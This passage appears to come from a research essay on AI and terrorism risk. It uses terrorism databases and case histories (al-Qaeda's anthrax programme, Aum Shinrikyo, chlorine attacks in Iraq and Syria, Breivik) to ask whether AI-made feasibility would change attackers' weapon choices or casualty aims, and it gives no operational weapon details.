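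Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, analysed 201,183 of these attacks over 49 years. Attackers used explosives in nearly 50 percent of them and firearms in 32 percent. They used chemical weapons in 344 attacks (0.17 percent) and biological weapons in 36. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) counts 433 CBRN attacks among the 181,691 in the database between 1970 and 2017 (0.24 percent).

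The GTD misses some attacks because START includes only those reported by at least one high-quality source. START (2020) describes its counts as conservative for places such as Syria and Yemen, where unbiased reporting is scarce. A shooting in a remote village is more likely to go unreported than a gas attack, so the CBRN share would probably be even smaller in a complete count.

### How many people an attack kills

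The version of the GTD that Our World in Data publishes ends in 2021. More recent totals come from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses a separate database kept by the risk company Dragonfly. Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, just under two per attack. The deadliest attack that year killed 120 people, and no other killed more than 100. In 2024, five attacks killed more than 100 people each, and the deadliest killed 237. In 2023, a single attack killed more than 1,100.

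According to START's *June News*, only 26.2 percent of the 2,976 crimes of terrorism or targeted violence in the United States from 2023 to 2025 caused any deaths or injuries. The crimes killed 491 people, or about one for every six crimes.

Because the distribution is so skewed, the average depends heavily on a few events. One more attack as deadly as the worst of 2023 would have raised the world's terrorism deaths in 2025 by about a fifth. If AI led just a few people to attempt attacks on that scale, and they succeeded, total deaths could rise more than they would from many small improvements to ordinary attacks.

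Casualty counts are poor evidence of what attackers intended. A bomb that fails in a crowded station and one that explodes in an empty office at night both kill no one, but the first attacker may have hoped to kill fifty people, while the second may have chosen the office because it was empty. Some attackers also cause more harm than they meant to.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents

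Binder and Ackerman's *Pick Your POICN* introduced START's separate database for these weapons, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). Unlike the GTD, it covers plots as well as attacks, including the earliest stage, which START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* calls "proto-plots". The original version had 517 events from 1990 to 2017, and attackers used a weapon in 224 of them.

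*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) records 593 events up to June 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Of these, 83.5 percent involved chemical agents and 9.9 percent, or 28, involved biological agents. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison that living things produce and that does not spread from person to person. The last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009.

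Biological agents are more common in plots than in attacks. They feature in about 132 events, or 22.3 percent of the total, and roughly one in five of these reached an attempted attack, compared with about half of the chemical events. These figures are approximate because some plotters explored both kinds of weapon, and police may have stopped more of the biological plots. They are still some evidence for the constraint explanation, since most of the plotters who showed an interest in biological weapons never tried to use one.

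The 284 attacks are known to have killed 546 people through CBRN effects over 35 years. In 2025, terrorist attacks with all kinds of weapons killed about that many people every five weeks. The CBRN attacks killed an average of 1.9 people each, about the same as the average for all terrorist attacks in 2025. The comparison is crude, because the two databases cover different periods and the CBRN death toll is unknown for 28 attacks. Still, CBRN attacks have not usually killed more people than other attacks, though they have injured many, with at least 5,845 injuries in total, or about 20 per attack.

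Many of the 284 CBRN attacks in the database were minor, so the total can't be used as a count of attempts at mass murder. Anti-abortion activists carried out 22 of the attacks, and the chemicals in the database range from sarin, a nerve agent, to butyric acid, which is known mainly for its smell.

The attacks also came in bursts. The cult Aum Shinrikyo accounted for a surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for another in 2007, and the Islamic State for a third between 2014 and 2017. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency. A few organisations with money, people and some freedom to operate have had a large effect on the totals.

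CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. In the 1990s, many experts thought mass-casualty attacks with unconventional weapons were imminent. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* quotes the analyst Brian Jenkins's remark that earlier terrorists "wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", which he later revised to say that they now wanted both. Others thought the collapse of the Soviet Union and better communications had put materials and expertise within reach. Information about almost everything became much easier to find as CBRN events declined, which is evidence against the view that easier access to information is enough by itself to increase attacks, though governments also spent heavily on stopping such plots.

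### Resources, ideology and what groups choose

Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, randomly sampled incidents from a database kept by RAND and a terrorism research institute in Oklahoma. They found that terrorist groups differed significantly in how they used weapons and in their strategies for technology. Researchers have used such differences to test whether groups' aims or their means better explain what they do.

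Koehler-Derrick and Milton compared guns and bombs and found that both mattered, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's summary. But their theory did not fit groups whose goals cross national borders, such as al-Qaeda. These groups have the most expansive goals, so the theory is hard to apply to mass-casualty attacks.

Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, examined which organisations kill the most people. They used a negative binomial model, a form of regression suited to counts where most values are low and a few are very high. An organisation's size, ideology, control of territory and connections with other groups were important predictors of how many people it killed, while its age, state sponsorship and host country's characteristics were not. Three of the four important predictors are broadly resources, but ideology remained important after the model accounted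 for them.

Lethality depends on success as well as intent, so studies of who pursues CBRN weapons give more direct evidence of what attackers choose. A 2012 study by Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer found that organisations were more likely to pursue these weapons if they were large, had more alliances or were based in authoritarian countries with strong links to the world economy. Inexperienced organisations were less likely to use or try to use them. Religious ideology by itself had no significant relationship with pursuit (START, *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key*), although many earlier writers, working from a few famous cases, had expected one.

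McCann's *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism* (2021) used another database and reached a different result. It found that the strongest predictors of pursuing CBRN weapons were acting as an individual, having an Islamic ideology and living in a country with little ethnic division. McCann included individuals and tested one religion, while the other study compared organisations and tested religion in general, so the two don't contradict each other outright. Individuals may also be easier to find in some countries than in others. Binder suspects that the United States dominates START's data on CBRN offenders largely because its courts publish so much.

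Asal, Avdan and Ackerman studied the actions and beliefs of 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. The researchers interpret such attacks as a sign of willingness to break taboos for shock value. If so, this willingness differs between groups and affects their choice of weapon, which supports the preference explanation. Beliefs about God may just be a poor measure of this willingness.

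A group's resources predict these choices more consistently than its ideology does, and its size and alliances are the most consistent predictors. This has some bearing on AI because it suggests that groups are more likely to try something when they think they can do it. If groups avoided CBRN weapons only because they didn't want them, there would be no obvious reason for larger and better-connected groups to pursue them more.

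However, a group of 5,000 people has more members who might look into a poison than a group of 50, even if no individual member is keener. Allies can pass on enthusiasm as well as expertise. A government at war with a large group also watches it closely, so researchers are more likely to hear about its failed experiments. None of these studies assigned groups their size or allies at random. A chatbot also can't supply materials or a safe place to work, as an ally can.

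### Why groups stay with familiar weapons

Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to Byman and Subrahmanian's CSIS brief. Ouvry's figures for explosives and firearms since 1970 add up to about 82 percent. The total has changed little despite the arrival of the internet, smartphones and cheap drones.

Byman and Subrahmanian argue that this is because most terrorist groups are technologically conservative. They are short of money and people, and few of their members are scientists or engineers. A new type of bomb that fails to explode embarrasses the organisation and wastes scarce time, and testing it properly would create more activity for the police to notice. The old methods still kill people and get attention, so anyone who proposes a complex new system has to show that it would work better.

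These groups do take up technology once others have shown that it works. Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based group, used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. The *Global Terrorism Index* counts 77 drone attacks in Colombia between 2024 and 2025, and attributes the turn to drone warfare by guerrilla groups there to the example of Ukraine. If this pattern holds, most groups would wait until someone else had shown that AI can help with a difficult weapon before trying it themselves.

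The argument is convincing about the past and the pace of change. It is less convincing about what groups want, because most of the reasons are costs or risks of experimenting, which AI might reduce. The 80 percent figure doesn't show what groups want either, because it would be the same if they were satisfied with guns and bombs or used them only for lack of a better option.

The percentage of attacks that use guns and bombs also doesn't show how many people attackers are trying to kill. The category covers everything from a pistol to a truck full of explosives, so attackers could start trying to kill ten times as many people without changing the percentage. Parachini (2001), in *Comparing Motives and Outcomes of Mass Casualty Terrorism*, found only three mass-casualty attacks with unconventional materials in the preceding 25 years, by the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon, the Tamil Tigers in Sri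 Lanka and Aum Shinrikyo in Japan. The most significant mass-casualty attacks of the 1990s, including those on the World Trade Center, Oklahoma City and the American embassies in Africa, were all conventional bombings. Parachini thought American policy might be paying too much attention to unconventional weapons and too little to mass killing by any means.

Groups have long had ways to kill large numbers of people without a biological weapon, but most of their attacks don't attempt it. A group that already has explosives and trained members could often choose a more crowded target, and a lack of technology can't easily explain why it doesn't. This is one of the better arguments for the preference explanation, at least for casualties. The argument is weaker for lone actors in rich countries, who may find a large bomb nearly as hard to obtain as a pathogen.

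### Lone actors and people with no supporters to lose

Most of the world's terrorism data is about organisations fighting wars. Four of them (the Islamic State, al-Shabaab in Somalia, the Pakistani Taliban and the Sahel group JNIM) were responsible for 70 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025, and only 1 percent of deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. These organisations hold territory, depend on local people and employ full-time fighters. The attacker AI developers typically have in mind, a novice with a laptop, has little in common with them, so worldwide averages are a poor basis for predicting his behaviour.

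In Western countries, by contrast, lone actors carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, and were three times as likely as groups of two or more to complete an attack. Lone attackers have no accomplices to inform on them, but they also have no one to help them, which may partly explain why they use guns or trucks.

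START keeps a separate list of 541 people who used or sought CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had criminal rather than ideological motives, 11 were Islamists and 12 were right-wing extremists. Twelve people on the list, all with criminal motives, carried out plots that each killed five or more people, 203 in total. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder thinks the others probably did not.

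These twelve killed far more people than most terrorists do, with agents that most terrorists never use and apparently without expert knowledge. So for some attacks of this kind, a lack of expertise, the usual explanation, can't have been what kept other people from trying. Twelve people over nine decades are too few to show what stopped them.

Byman and Subrahmanian exclude cults and what the FBI now calls "nihilistic violent extremists" from their argument. The FBI applies the term to people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred for society and want to cause its collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Many of them seek mass casualties, and they have no supporters to restrain them. Aum Shinrikyo, the standard example of a cult with such aims, was exceptional in ability as well as intent because it had many scientists and engineers.

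The records are least informative about attackers who hate everybody. START's main CBRN database includes only cases with some sign of an ideological motive, which excludes purely criminal ones. Such an attacker may fit either category or neither. To fill part of the gap, START has begun a database of criminal CBRN events, with 71 cases so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals were responsible for 87 percent of them, and the 71 events caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. A high casualty count doesn't prove that the offender intended it, since Binder notes that some of the large counts were unintended and resulted from ignorance or indifference.

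### Unwilling or unable

These choices show only what attackers preferred among the options they thought they had, which is the main difficulty in using the records to predict what AI will change. If no attacker could obtain a certain weapon, the records would contain no attacks with it, however many attackers wanted it.

A little arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Treat each attack as one person's decision, and suppose that people use a CBRN weapon only if they are both willing and able. Then

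share of attacks using CBRN = w × f

where w is the share of attackers who would use such a weapon if they could, and f is the share of those willing attackers who can. The GTD gives the left side as 0.24 percent. It gives neither w nor f, and very different pairs of values produce the same result.

| Willing (w) | Able, among the willing (f) | CBRN share in the records | CBRN share if f doubled | CBRN share if all the willing were able |
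|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 100% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 24% | 0.24% | 0.48% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.24% | 0.48% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.48% | 100% |

The first row is the pure preference explanation and the last is the pure constraint explanation. Nobody believes either extreme, but even the two middle rows differ tenfold in how bad things could eventually get. An early rise in CBRN attacks would not show which of these two is right, because doubling f has the same effect in both.

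Harmouch (2026), in the *Washington Quarterly*, leans towards constraint as the explanation for attackers' past choice of weapons. Harmouch argues that the technical barriers that once confined weapons of mass destruction to states are now eroding, and points to strategic intent among al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Byman and Subrahmanian, looking at much the same history, stress that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Both views can be right if interest in mass-casualty attacks is low overall but high in a few organisations.

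Casualty aims pose the same problem, and the attackers are often dead or lying. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reviewed the closest that non-state actors have come to using weapons of mass destruction. In every case, including the Tokyo subway attack of 1995, either the perpetrators' intentions or the number of casualties is in doubt.

### Foiled and abandoned plots

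Plots can reveal aims that attackers never managed to carry out. According to the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, launched attacks are what remains after the security services have done their job, and a dataset of attacks alone may misrepresent the scale and nature of terrorism. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, tested this on jihadism in Europe and found that common research designs can give different results depending on whether they count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem. The factors identified in the studies of lethality may therefore include some that help a group evade the police, as well as those that make it want to kill.

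Abandoned plots are especially useful because the plotters themselves decided to stop. START knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and at least 12 of them (37.5 percent) led to a conventional plot. A British couple, for example, first planned to use a toxin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped an early plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plot, which the authorities stopped.

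People like these would look like ordinary bombers in the GTD if their bombs had gone off. Binder thinks the perpetrators of many successful conventional attacks may have considered a CBRN weapon first, though this has not been demonstrated. If they did, w is higher than their final choices suggest. But 32 plots in more than three decades is few compared with the thousands of conventional attacks each year, and 20 of the 32 are not known to have led to a conventional plot.

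Binder also raises the possibility that a CBRN plot may be so unlikely to succeed that governments would do better not to take steps that might push the plotters towards a bomb. Such a switch would reverse the choice of the man who gives up a stabbing for a biological weapon he can't make.

One bias in data on foiled plots exaggerates attackers' ambitions, because difficult attacks take longer to prepare and are therefore more likely to be discovered. Suppose that each week of preparation carries a 2 percent risk of discovery, and that a simple attack takes 4 weeks to prepare and a difficult one takes 50. The police would then stop about 8 percent of the simple plots and 64 percent of the difficult ones. If there were 100 simple plots and 10 difficult ones, the difficult plots would make up 9 percent of all plots but about 45 percent of the foiled ones. They would make up less than 4 percent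 of the attacks, even if every undiscovered plot succeeded, so a researcher who used only attacks would underestimate attackers' ambitions.

Another bias comes from police methods. *American Jihadi Terrorism*, which compares killings with unsuccessful plots, discusses a complaint from human rights and civil liberties groups that people who plan attacks with informants and undercover agents may be unlike real terrorists. An undercover agent might suggest a larger bomb or a more famous target than the suspect would have thought of alone. The case file would then be a poor record of what the suspect wanted, though it might show fairly well how he responded when someone made a bigger attack look feasible.

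A plot's seriousness is also hard to judge. In Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016), Crenshaw and LaFree observe that even success and failure in terrorism are often hard to tell apart. A proto-plot may be little more than talk. Foiled plots also overrepresent teenagers, who plan less well. Between 2022 and 2025, Western security services stopped 97 percent of plots involving a minor but only 68 percent of those involving adults alone.

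None of these databases capture plotters who change their minds in private. START relies entirely on public sources and has not interviewed offenders for its list of individuals. Binder thinks interviews with current and former prisoners could add a great deal, but they would be expensive and raise ethical problems. He also recommends more research on why attackers choose CBRN weapons over conventional ones.

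## Groups that sought chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

Databases record what attackers did, but seldom the order in which they formed their ideas. For a few groups, captured files and interviews with prisoners preserve some of that order. If a group already wanted to kill a great many people before it believed it could acquire a more difficult weapon, that belief may have changed its choice of weapon but can't have created its casualty aim. If the belief came first, it may have done both.

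### Al-Qaeda's biological programme

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its Military Committee, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies were "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply" from easily obtained materials. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American-led attack on Afghanistan. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*.

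Zawahiri's message is unusually good evidence of how feasible he thought the weapons were, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no public to frighten. But he was arguing for a new project, which gave him a reason to make it sound easy. He counted the likely number of victims as an advantage of the weapons, so he already wanted many deaths when he wrote.

The next month he and Atif started a chemical and biological programme, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The 9/11 Commission put the cost of the September 11 plot at $400,000 to $500,000, so the two men had committed comparatively little money to their new belief. Looking into a weapon costs far less than building one, so people may start looking into one when it seems only slightly more feasible than before.

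Al-Qaeda had already killed more than 200 people in August 1998, when it bombed two American embassies in East Africa. Militants close to it had aimed at mass killing even earlier. Ramzi Yousef, whose uncle Khalid Sheikh Mohammed later planned the September 11 attacks, led the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. According to an account on the CIA's website, a Secret Service agent testified that Yousef wanted casualties heavy enough to make Americans realise they were at war.

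The group's interest in unconventional weapons was older too. Pita and Gunaratna report that al-Qaeda's structure in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and that Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Transcripts quoted in The New York Review of Books show that lawyers at the embassy bombings trial questioned the prosecution's first witness about chemical weapons allegedly made in Khartoum. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan and that a test found it genuine, but Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), thinks the group very likely bought only radioactive waste. If Harmouch's price is right, al-Qaeda had spent hundreds of times more on seeking a nuclear weapon than it first gave to "Yogurt".

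So Zawahiri's enemies can't have introduced al-Qaeda to weapons of mass destruction in general. He probably meant that they had drawn its attention to biological weapons, which by 1999 looked like the easiest unconventional weapon. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* similarly allows that al-Qaeda may have taken up biological weapons out of frustration with a stalled nuclear programme, or because it wanted them for their own sake.

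### How the programme ended

Zawahiri thought that hiring a specialist would be the quickest, safest and cheapest approach. In 1999 al-Qaeda sent a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, to look for materials in Europe. He wrote back that he had failed and needed more money, and in 2000 Zawahiri dropped him. His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, whom al-Qaeda found through the South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiya. Sufaat worked in Kandahar until the American-led intervention of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

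Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had both the intent and the technical ability for a major attack, and that pressure from the United States and its allies prevented one. That pressure ended the work in Kandahar, but it doesn't explain why al-Qaeda got little further than a dismissed scientist and an unfinished laboratory in the previous two years, when it had a safe haven. Harmouch writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains, while Pita and Gunaratna say that Rauf never got a dangerous one and describe the whole effort as a series of failed attempts to recruit people with access. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had first estimated, but how close it came to succeeding is still uncertain.

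Al-Qaeda's leaders believed biological weapons were easy to make, so they added a cheap side project to develop them. It did not replace their main plan, and they went ahead with the hijacked-aircraft attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people.

Later leaders have openly tied their plans to feasibility. In a text written in 2020 and published in 2022, Zawahiri's former deputy Abu Muhammad al-Masri predicted that weapons of mass destruction would be within jihadists' reach in a few years, and that "the equation will change" when they were. Harmouch reads this and several later publications as signs of renewed intent. These texts are also propaganda, and their writers may want the weapons for something other than killing. Saif al-Adel, now al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that possessing the weapons was essential but that using them would depend on what the enemy did. Bin Laden told a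 journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, though neither programme could have provided one then. A group that wants to deter people gains from seeming capable, so its boasts are poor evidence of how many people it means to kill.

### Whether public warnings prompted the interest

Zawahiri did not say which enemies' worries he had heard. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up later in Afghanistan. The former CIA director George Tenet instead dates al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

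Both accounts could be true, because the attack in Tokyo did much to prompt the American warnings. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how a fear that officials had rarely voiced in public became a standard theme of American policy. Four months after the attack, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator predicted more like it. At Senate hearings that autumn, senators said a new era of terrorism had begun. A few scholars objected but had little influence. One of them, David Rapoport, thought that no such threshold had been crossed and that money spent on the threat would be wasted. Zawahiri may therefore have learned from Aum's example through the American reaction to it.

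The evidence supports only the fairly narrow claim that warnings seem to have changed what one group noticed and how easy it thought a weapon would be to obtain. By then the group was already killing hundreds of people at a time and trying to buy uranium, so the warnings did not create its desire for mass killing.

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and dominated the news. Many copycat hoaxes followed, but bioterrorism did not increase overall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use*. The publicity seems to have attracted people to the easiest version of the attack, a hoax, which requires no weapon.

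Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum, drew the opposite conclusion from Zawahiri's. After his followers had repeatedly failed with biological weapons, he decided that Americans had exaggerated the danger to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. It is unclear which statements he meant, since Reader finds few public warnings before 1995. He may have been looking for someone to blame.

Responses to warnings can also lead to more warnings. Leitenberg (2005) observes in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that the discovery of al-Qaeda's biological work helped turn American attention almost entirely to bioterrorism. Within four years the federal government had committed almost $30 billion to countering it, with virtually no analysis of how large the threat was.

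AI executives now issue warnings of the same kind. Bergen cites one from June 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI cautioned that some systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. He takes it more seriously than the claims politicians made before the Iraq war because it comes from the industry itself, though companies that sell AI may also benefit when people think it is powerful. Ending such warnings would be a mistake, because they help to justify safeguards and the cost of screening. Zawahiri's message suggests a smaller change, which is to avoid describing the weapons as simple to make. That claim caught his attention, and his own scientist soon found that it was wrong.

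### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the best-documented case of a group that kept trying to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the group's decisions from interviews and correspondence with its former leaders, as part of a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, summarises the findings.

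Asahara founded Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and was soon predicting an apocalypse. He first taught that his followers should avert it, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. In 1989, members murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The final change in Asahara's teaching seems to have come after the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

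While Asahara was considering the lawyer's murder, he asked his disciples what the most potent poison was, and one of them answered botulinum toxin. They killed the lawyer by other means, but after the election Asahara remembered the toxin and ordered his followers to acquire it for use against the public. A chatbot could also supply an answer like the one that introduced him to the weapon, but his aims grew because of his doctrine and his humiliation, not because of that answer.

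Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, had a terrible sense of what was feasible. Members investigated plasma guns, enormous mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Aum already thought weapons were far more feasible than they were, so with a group like this, the danger is that AI would actually help it build them. An honest assistant might even have discouraged Aum by explaining how hard its plans were.

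Aum had money and some people with relevant skills. US Senate staff who visited Japan in 1995 confirmed that it recruited from the military, the police and technical fields, and seemed to pick out people with unusual skills, according to their report on the Federation of American Scientists website. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but had little practical experience with bacteria. Danzig thinks this lack of experience mattered a great deal. He said in the CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that biological work takes a "hands-on feel", whereas chemical work is familiar to properly trained chemists.

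In 1990 members of Aum Shinrikyo released what they believed was toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. It resumed work in 1992 with anthrax, failed with it in 1993, and returned to the toxin, which also failed. Its chemists had been working at the same time, and as the biological attacks failed the cult turned to chemical weapons. Its sarin attacks killed people, including 13 on the Tokyo subway.

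Aum kept its plan for mass killing throughout, but switched to whichever weapon it could get to work. Reader observes that whenever the cult managed to produce a noxious weapon, it tried to use it on the public. Aum fits the constraint explanation better than any other group in the literature, because once it had decided on mass murder, only its own incompetence seems to have held it back.

Each attack that the police missed also made the next one seem less risky. Bleek describes a gradual escalation in which the first crimes lowered inhibitions, bound the dozen or so members of the inner circle to one another, and went unpunished. In the choice model, this lower perceived risk raised the cult's ambition without any improvement in its technical ability.

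Aum Shinrikyō had spent years preparing for the end of the world, but it carried out the subway attack in a hurry. Asahara learned on 18 March 1995 that a police raid was approaching and ordered followers to prepare sarin, and they attacked two days later. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the aim was probably to cause chaos and avert the raid.

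### Chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria

Militants in Iraq had wanted chemical weapons for years before they obtained the materials to make them. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who founded what became al-Qaeda in Iraq, had come close to a mass-casualty chemical attack in Jordan in 2004, according to Harmouch. After his death, the group was already killing crowds with ordinary bombs when it set off a series of chlorine bombs from late 2006 to mid-2007. Chlorine was widely available in the region for treating water.

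Adding chlorine changed the weapon but did not produce more deaths. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. American forces meanwhile secured supplies and killed or captured many of the bombers, so it is hard to say whether the attacks stopped because they did not work or because the network had lost people and materials.

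According to Ackerman and Jacome's *WMD Terrorism* (2018), the group's successor, the Islamic State, revived the idea in 2014, when it was seizing territory and could capture, buy or make military hardware. This is perhaps the clearest case of a group moving to a weapon that was harder to acquire because its means had grown. The Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it produced mustard gas, though at low concentrations.

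But the Islamic State used these weapons mostly on the battlefield, against Iraqi soldiers and Kurdish fighters, for purposes that Ackerman and Jacome call tactical. The group chose a more ambitious weapon but did not aim for more casualties in each attack. It had about 30,000 fighters, drew 40,000 foreign recruits over its lifetime and could tax a population larger than New York City's, yet it could not build an effective programme. Bergen reasonably takes this as evidence of how high the barriers were, but the group was also fighting a war on several fronts and may have had better uses for its engineers.

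### Individuals whose plans shrank, and one whose did not grow

Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, recommended biological weapons in his manifesto, above all anthrax, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any or could have used them. Breivik told the court in 2012 that he had first intended to set off several car bombs, but found them much harder to make than he expected and settled for one bomb and a shooting. The bomb killed eight people and the shooting killed 69.

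Breivik still wanted mass casualties each time he switched to a simpler weapon, and most of his victims died in the shooting, the least technical part of his attack. If his account is true, he reduced his plan to match his ability, so an AI assistant that made the bombs easier to build could have let him carry out the larger plan. In that case, AI would have changed the weapon and the number of targets, but only by bringing them closer to what he originally wanted.

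Other individuals have underestimated how hard a weapon is to make. Bergen lists three men linked to jihadist groups whom the authorities connected with efforts to make the poison ricin, in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025. None of them used it. Pita and Gunaratna describe the instructions for toxins in jihadist manuals as useless, so the manuals are a good example of a false affordance. The manuals may well have drawn would-be killers towards a weapon that was unlikely to work for them, though nobody knows what the three men would have done otherwise.

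Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held solely responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, was a biological weapons researcher for the US government, with expertise and access that Aum and al-Qaeda never had. Ackerman and Jacome point out that he made a sophisticated agent but sent it by post, well short of a catastrophic scale. Bergen compares him with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and killed 49 people with guns at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters did. Ivins died before any trial, so his aims remain uncertain, but his case shows that a person can have access to a very dangerous weapon and not try to kill as many people as it allows.

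### What came first

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Aims before the harder weapon | What made it seem possible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda, 1999 | Already killing hundreds with bombs | Enemies' warnings, Western books | Unfinished programme; thousands killed with aircraft |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 | Murder of individuals, then mass killing after the election | A disciple's suggestion, trained recruits, great self-confidence | Biological attacks failed; sarin killed |
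| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | Already bombing crowds | Chlorine at hand | Deaths from the blasts, not the gas |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Already killing on a large scale | Territory, money, equipment | Dozens of battlefield attacks, limited effect |
| Breivik, 2011 | Mass killing | Little beyond his own writing | One bomb and a shooting |

None of these cases clearly shows that believing a weapon was feasible made anyone want to kill large numbers of people. Aum comes closest, since Asahara had heard of the toxin before he decided on mass murder, but he made that decision for other reasons. Feasibility influenced the choice of weapon much more. Aum dropped biological weapons for chemical ones, the Islamic State revived an old project when it had the means, and Breivik reduced the number of bombs he planned from several to one.

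Al-Qaeda spent little on biological weapons and continued with its conventional plot, so it lost almost nothing when the biological effort failed. Aum spent millions and kept going through years of failure, although a truck bomb might have killed more people sooner. A model in which attackers pick the option most likely to succeed fits al-Qaeda fairly well but Aum badly.

Some people want a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon for its own sake. Ackerman and Jacome describe Asahara's attachment to weapons of mass destruction as almost fetishistic, and mention two Americans, Denys Ray Hughes and Thomas Leahy, who were fascinated by poisons of all kinds. They also list motives such as status among rival groups and the special fear that invisible weapons cause. Someone like this chooses the weapon before setting a casualty aim or judging whether the weapon is feasible. AI assistance that made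 the weapon seem easier to obtain would serve a wish that has little to do with the number of deaths.

All of these cases share a selection bias, since researchers study them because the people involved sought or used such a weapon. Everyone in the sample wanted the weapon to some degree and had some belief that it was possible, so the sample can't show how often the belief alone leads people to seek such a weapon. Cohen's bag of sugar appeared on national television, and the evidence links it, loosely, to one group. Any other violent people who saw the broadcast and kept building ordinary bombs are missing from the case histories.

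Unused opportunities are easier to find for radiological weapons. Ackerman and Jacome count close to 400 incidents between 1990 and 2010 in which high-threat radioactive material fell out of regulatory control, and say that the number has since doubled. Yet they knew of only one incident involving a radiological agent between 2012 and 2018. Most terrorists presumably never learned that the material was missing, so these figures don't reliably measure their restraint. They do suggest that there is seldom anyone who both wants the loose material and knows where it is.

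The surviving evidence is also lopsided. Researchers know about al-Qaeda's programme because an army overran its offices, and about Aum's because its imprisoned leaders, some of them on death row, were willing to talk. Like the databases, these sources miss any group that considered such a weapon and quietly decided against it.

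## What attackers did when a method became easier or harder

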